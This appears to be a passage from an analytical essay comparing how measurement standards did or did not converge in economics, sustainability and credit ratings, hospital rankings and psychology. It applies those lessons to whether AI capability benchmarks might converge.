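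GDP also leaves out leisure, the distribution of income and most damage to the environment. Kuznets warned in the 1934 report that one can hardly infer a nation's welfare from its income. The UN launched the Human Development Index in 1990 as an alternative to GDP. It combines life expectancy, education and income per person, the last of which is closely related to GDP. The European Commission and others held a conference called "Beyond GDP" in 2007. In 2009, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended a set of indicators instead of a single replacement. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched an index in 2011 that lets users choose their own weights, much like the tool that Jung and colleagues built for ranking AI models.

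All these measures still supplement GDP. Critics agree that GDP omits too much but disagree about what should replace it, and a dashboard of twenty indicators can't produce a headline such as "the economy grew by 2%". GDP is also written into laws and treaties. European Union rules set a reference limit of 3% of GDP for government deficits, so governments would have to renegotiate the rule before they could stop calculating GDP.

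Some of the criticism of GDP has led to changes in the national accounts. The 2025 revision treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, which lowers net domestic product, a companion measure, but does not change GDP. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN members promised to develop measures of progress that would "complement and go beyond" GDP.

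## Fields in which rival measures have persisted

Investors choose among competing ratings of how responsibly companies behave, patients among competing rankings of hospitals, and psychologists among hundreds of questionnaires for depression alone. No single standard has replaced these measures, though all three groups would find one convenient.

### Company sustainability ratings

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six leading raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. At a correlation of 0.54, one rater's scores account for about 29% of the variation in another's (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Some companies in one rater's top tenth were rated below average by others.

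Raters can disagree because they cover different topics (scope), give topics different importance (weight), or judge the same topic by different evidence (measurement). For example, one rater may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. To separate the three causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying, and estimated the weight each rater gave each category.

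Here is a made-up company with scores from two raters, where 0 is average and the weights are in brackets:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 2 (0.5) | 0 (0.5) |
| Labour practices | 1 (0.3) | 1 (0.5) |
| Lobbying | −1 (0.2) | not covered |
| Overall rating | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Only A covers lobbying, which contributes −0.2 to the gap between the ratings. To isolate the effect of measurement, the method applies the same weights to both raters' scores on the topics they share. With weights of 0.5 for pollution and 0.4 for labour practices, the disagreement about pollution contributes 1.0. The remaining −0.2 comes from the raters' different weights, and the three parts add up to the gap of 0.6.

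If $\Delta$ is the gap for each company and $\Delta_s$ the part of it that comes from source $s$, that source's share of the disagreement across all companies is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta_s, \Delta)}{\text{Var}(\Delta)}$$

On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Agreeing on a formula would therefore achieve little, because the raters disagree mostly about the facts that go into it, sometimes even facts in public records.

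The split between scope and measurement depends partly on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had nothing in common, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. With 26 broader categories, measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60%. A different statistical method made scope as important as measurement. Weight played a minor role in all these versions.

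Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. This "rater effect" explains about 15% of the variation in category scores. It may arise because each analyst covers a company rather than a topic, so a good general impression affects every score. Averaging several raters' scores may not remove such errors, because they aren't random.

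### Why credit ratings agree

Credit ratings grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between agencies' credit ratings at 99%. They calculated this by converting letter grades from a 1998 dataset into whole numbers, so it is only an illustration, but it is far higher than 54%.

Credit agencies all try to predict the same event, a default, which happens when a borrower fails to pay what it owes. Suppose an agency gives 1,000 companies a high grade and another 1,000 a low one. If 10 of the first group and 200 of the second default over the next five years, the agency has ranked the two groups correctly. If 150 of the first group and 140 of the second default, investors will know that its grades were useless. Sustainability scores can't be checked this way, because no event can prove that a company with a score of 80 deserved 50.

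Credit ratings may also agree more because accounting standards have converged over the past century, so agencies work from similar data, while companies have much more freedom in what they report about sustainability. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main agencies all gave top grades to many mortgage securities, and defaults exposed the mistake only after investors had lost money.

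Berg (2025), in a later summary also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects sustainability ratings to keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against regulators imposing one rating, which they say would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate, and remove the incentive to improve it. They also think the existing ratings contain useful information, especially about how sustainability relates to stock returns. They would rather have companies disclose comparable data and let raters compete to interpret it.

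### Hospital ratings

Hospitals produce outcomes that anyone can check, such as deaths and infections, but their ratings disagree too. Austin, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *National hospital ratings systems share few common scores and may generate confusion*, compared four American systems, run by U.S. News & World Report, Consumer Reports, Healthgrades and the Leapfrog Group. All four rated 83 of the same hospitals, and The Hospitalist reports that they did not unanimously call any of these either a high or a low performer. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated highly, only 10% got a high rating from another, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Which hospitals are best or worst?*

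The 10% figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because some systems are stricter than others. Suppose one system gives its top grade to 800 hospitals and another to 20. Even if all 20 are among the 800, only 2.5% of the top-rated hospitals have the top grade from both.

But the systems also had different aims. U.S. News looked for the best places to treat very difficult cases, partly by asking doctors about hospitals' reputations. Leapfrog and Consumer Reports focused on safety, and Healthgrades on deaths and complications, so they favoured different kinds of hospital. NEJM Journal Watch notes that major teaching hospitals did especially well with U.S. News, small and Midwestern ones with Consumer Reports, and private ones with Leapfrog.

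A hospital's death rate is also harder to interpret than a borrower's default, because hospitals treat different patients. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 people:

| | Severe cases | Deaths | Mild cases | Deaths | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 1 (1%) | 9.1% |
| Hospital B | 100 | 12 (12%) | 900 | 18 (2%) | 3.0% |

Hospital A is safer for both kinds of patient, but its overall death rate is three times as high. A rater has to adjust for how ill the patients were, and different adjustments can produce different rankings. Success rates from real use of AI have the same problem if people give stronger models harder tasks.

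The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, introduced its own overall star rating for hospitals in 2016. Unlike a magazine, the agency can demand data from hospitals, but U.S. News, Leapfrog and Healthgrades kept publishing their own ratings.

### Depression scales

Researchers usually measure depression with a single questionnaire and draw conclusions about depression in general. Fried (2017), in *The 52 symptoms of major depression*, checked whether seven common scales cover the same symptoms. For two scales with symptom lists $A$ and $B$, overlap is the number of symptoms on both lists divided by the number on either:

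$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Fried found an average overlap of 0.36 among the seven scales. Two scales with 15 symptoms each would have this overlap if they shared 8 of their 22 distinct symptoms. The seven scales covered 52 symptoms, of which 40% appeared on only one scale and 12% on all seven. A patient could therefore improve noticeably on one scale and less on another, depending on which symptoms a treatment relieves.

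The result depends on how finely one divides the symptoms. *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires* (Böke, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with a language model that sorted the questions into only 20 symptoms. The average overlap rose to 0.57, probably because the broader categories hid some differences. For questionnaires on five other conditions, such as mania and sleep disorders, the average was between 0.34 and 0.46.

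Depression scales with different questions can still rank patients similarly, because people with one symptom often have others. Low overlap between the scales' questions is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than the low correlations between sustainability ratings.

### A growing number of measures

Researchers have published more than 280 measures of depression since 1918, according to a 2006 count cited in *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*. Across psychology, most measures appear in only one or two studies. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, compare them to toothbrushes because psychologists don't want to use anyone else's. Researchers like to promote their own brands, and suitable existing measures are hard to find in such a large literature, where 15 different tests are called "job satisfaction scale".

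A few scales have become very popular, with more than 10,000 recorded uses each, but the field as a whole isn't converging. Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *A Fragmented Field*, found that researchers publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year and that fragmentation is increasing. An online supplement, *A fragmented field*, summarises the spread of use with a diversity number,

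$$D = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is measure $i$'s share of all uses. The formula is closely related to perplexity, and $D$ is the number of equally popular measures that would give the same spread. It is 132 in cognitive psychology, 499 in health and clinical psychology, and 919 in personality and social psychology.

Measures can multiply even when they all reflect nearly the same thing. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) gave 3,439 Americans measures of romantic relationships. A single general factor accounted for the vast majority of the variance shared by 34 common measures, although researchers treat many of them as measures of separate qualities, such as trust and intimacy. An earlier project had found 1,148 differently named relationship variables in data from 29 laboratories.

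The general factor here may partly be an artefact. Kim and colleagues think people answer specific questions according to how happy they are overall, so someone in a good relationship may report many hugs without remembering any. Whatever its cause, this factor hasn't led researchers to agree on one measure, and proof that AI models have one general ability wouldn't necessarily lead to agreement either.

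*Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* (Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues, 2024) defends having many measures. A questionnaire for adults may need different wording for children, and rival theories of psychopathy need different tests. The paper points out that general mental ability has about as many tests as anything in psychology, and that the close agreement among those tests is the reason to trust them. This is a good argument for having several independent measures, which Regnault also needed to compare thermometers, but a weaker defence of the thousands of measures that nobody uses again, because a test used in only one study can't confirm much about other tests.

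### Attempts to require a common measure

Large funders of mental health research announced plans in 2020 to standardise measurement. Their initiative, which journals also support, recommends four instruments, including the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale. Iliescu and colleagues criticised the plan for imposing uniformity across very different situations.

Six years later, Krause, Gosling and colleagues (2026), in *Building the Field with Harmonized and Context-Sensitive Measurement in Mental Health*, still put the number of outcome measures in use at more than 4,200. Fewer than half of depression studies report outcomes that other researchers can combine. These figures show that the field is still far from a common measure. They don't prove that the initiative has failed, since they may include older studies and a funder's rules affect only the research it pays for.

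Elson and colleagues also propose rules for journals. Authors would have to show that a new measure doesn't duplicate an old one, and editors would reject studies that use new measures without independent evidence of validity. Iliescu and colleagues expect such rules to have little effect unless journals and funders enforce them.

A group of European psychotherapy clinics chose a less demanding approach. According to *Developing a European Psychotherapy Consortium (EPoC)*, the organisers thought that changing each clinic's questionnaires would be difficult and possibly impractical, so they proposed that every clinic keep its own and add the same single question. One question can't measure much, but it would give the clinics a measure in common.

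Researchers have also used item response theory to link several depression scales to one called PROMIS, so they can convert a score on one scale into an approximate score on another. The ECI uses the same idea. Linking scales makes results easier to compare, but it also reduces the pressure to choose one, because each clinic can keep its preferred scale and use a conversion table.

### Conditions for convergence

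The table compares these fields with the ones that settled on a standard. Credit ratings are a mixed case because several agencies survive but their ratings nearly agree.

| Field | Theory of the quantity | Checkable outcome | Single main use | Body able to require it | Cost of using another measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Partly, through fixed points | No | Governments, for units | Low, since units convert exactly | One standard |
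| Computer speed | No | Yes, running time | No | No, manufacturers agreed | Moderate | One main test suite |
| Machine translation | No | Partly, human judgment | Yes, comparing research systems | No, but reviewers can insist | High, since old results become hard to compare | One standard for about 20 years |
| National output | Partly | No | Yes, managing an economy | Governments and the UN | High, because laws refer to it | One standard |
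| Credit ratings | Partly | Yes, default | Yes, judging loans | Financial regulators | High where rules refer to ratings | Rivals that nearly agree |
| Sustainability ratings | No | No | No | None has imposed one | Low | Rivals that disagree |
| Hospital ratings | No | Several | No | Medicare, for data | Low for patients | Rivals that disagree |
| Depression scales | Disputed | No single one | No | Funders and journals, in part | High for clinics | Many rivals |
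| AI models | No | Yes for many tasks, not for general ability | No | Regulators, in part | Low so far | Several rivals |

Each field that reached a standard or close agreement had a theory of the quantity being measured, an outcome that could settle disputes, or one main use. Sustainability, hospital and depression measures have none of these in a clear form. Hospital measures come closest, but there are several outcomes, and raters disagree about which matter most.

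An authority seems neither necessary nor sufficient for one measure to become standard. BLEU became standard without one, and the US government's star rating for hospitals didn't displace private ratings. National output is the strongest example of an authority establishing a measure, but the governments that imposed it also had an urgent use for it.

Because switching measures is difficult, fields tend to keep the ones they already use. This kept BLEU in use in machine translation, but in psychotherapy it keeps many questionnaires in use because each clinic has its own records and habits. The difficulty of switching therefore favours a universal metric only after most people have adopted it.

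### Where AI models stand

AI has no theory of general capability that testers can use to measure it. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is precise, but nobody can compute it. Prediction loss has a solid basis in information theory, but that theory concerns compression and doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

Of the conditions that favor agreement on one measure, AI best meets the need for clear outcomes. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program, and a client can accept or reject a freelance project. Each result is clear, much like a loan default. But a default means nearly the same thing for every borrower, while a correct proof is little evidence that a model can handle customer complaints. Agreement therefore seems more likely on separate measures for mathematics or coding than on one measure for everything.

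AI models also lack a single main use, but a government could give the metric one, as wartime governments did for measures of national output. If governments or companies agreed to slow AI development at certain levels of capability, as Pachocki and Kaplan have discussed, they would need a shared way to tell when a model had reached one of those levels. The winning measure might then suit regulators but be of little use to buyers.

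Regulators have some power to require a measure, as the EU's compute threshold shows. So far, though, users lose almost nothing by ignoring a particular capability index, because they can look at another website and researchers can often test old models again. That would change if contracts or laws began to name a specific index.

AI benchmarks correlate more strongly with one another than sustainability ratings do, even though the benchmarks test different skills and the raters were all trying to judge the same quality. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, slightly higher than the correlation between the two sustainability raters that agreed most. However, Epoch measured agreement in rank order, and the wide range of release dates among the models it compared probably raises the figure.

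Researchers could also use Berg and colleagues' method to measure how much of the disagreement among AI indices comes from the choice of tasks, how testers score them, and the weights. Weights explained very little of the disagreement about companies, but they might explain more for the leading AI models, whose index scores are often very close. Across the full range of models, weights would probably matter much less.

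The European clinics' solution would suit AI testers. Artificial Analysis, SemiAnalysis and Anthropic could each keep their own tests and add a few shared ones, run at the same settings, to link their scales. The shared tests would need regular replacement, and developers would have a strong incentive to train for them.

### Limits of the comparison

Eight fields are too few to show which conditions matter. Even if each of the five conditions were simply present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, most of which don't appear in the table. Several entries are also debatable. One could argue that hospital ratings have a main use, helping patients choose, or that comparing research systems was only one use of translation metrics. Whoever fills in such a table also already knows how each field turned out, which makes it easy to find conditions that fit.

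The choice of fields is biased too. Temperature and national output are famous because their measures became standard, and researchers studied sustainability and hospital ratings because the disagreement was already troubling people. Fields in which rival measures give similar results without attracting attention, or in which a standard soon disappeared, are less likely to come to mind. The share of fields in the table that converged is therefore no evidence of how likely AI is to converge.

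AI also changes much faster than most of the things in the table. Ice melts at the same temperature as in Halley's day, so scientists could spend 160 years improving their thermometers. Depression scales from the 1960s are still usable, but AI benchmarks become outdated within a few years, and a theory that fits today's models might not fit their successors. The closest precedent is computer speed, because computers also improved quickly and manufacturers tuned them to the tests. SPEC responded by replacing its test programs, but it could always measure their running time in seconds. AI testers have no equally obvious unit for general capability.

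AI testers have an easier job than raters of hospitals or companies in one respect, because they can give two models identical tasks, repeat them hundreds of times and change one setting at a time. Nobody can send the same patients through two hospitals or make a company repeat a year under different conditions. If two testers disagree about which model is better at coding, they can exchange tests and find out whether the tasks, the software or the scoring caused the disagreement. They could settle many measurement disputes this way, provided developers give them access to the same model versions.
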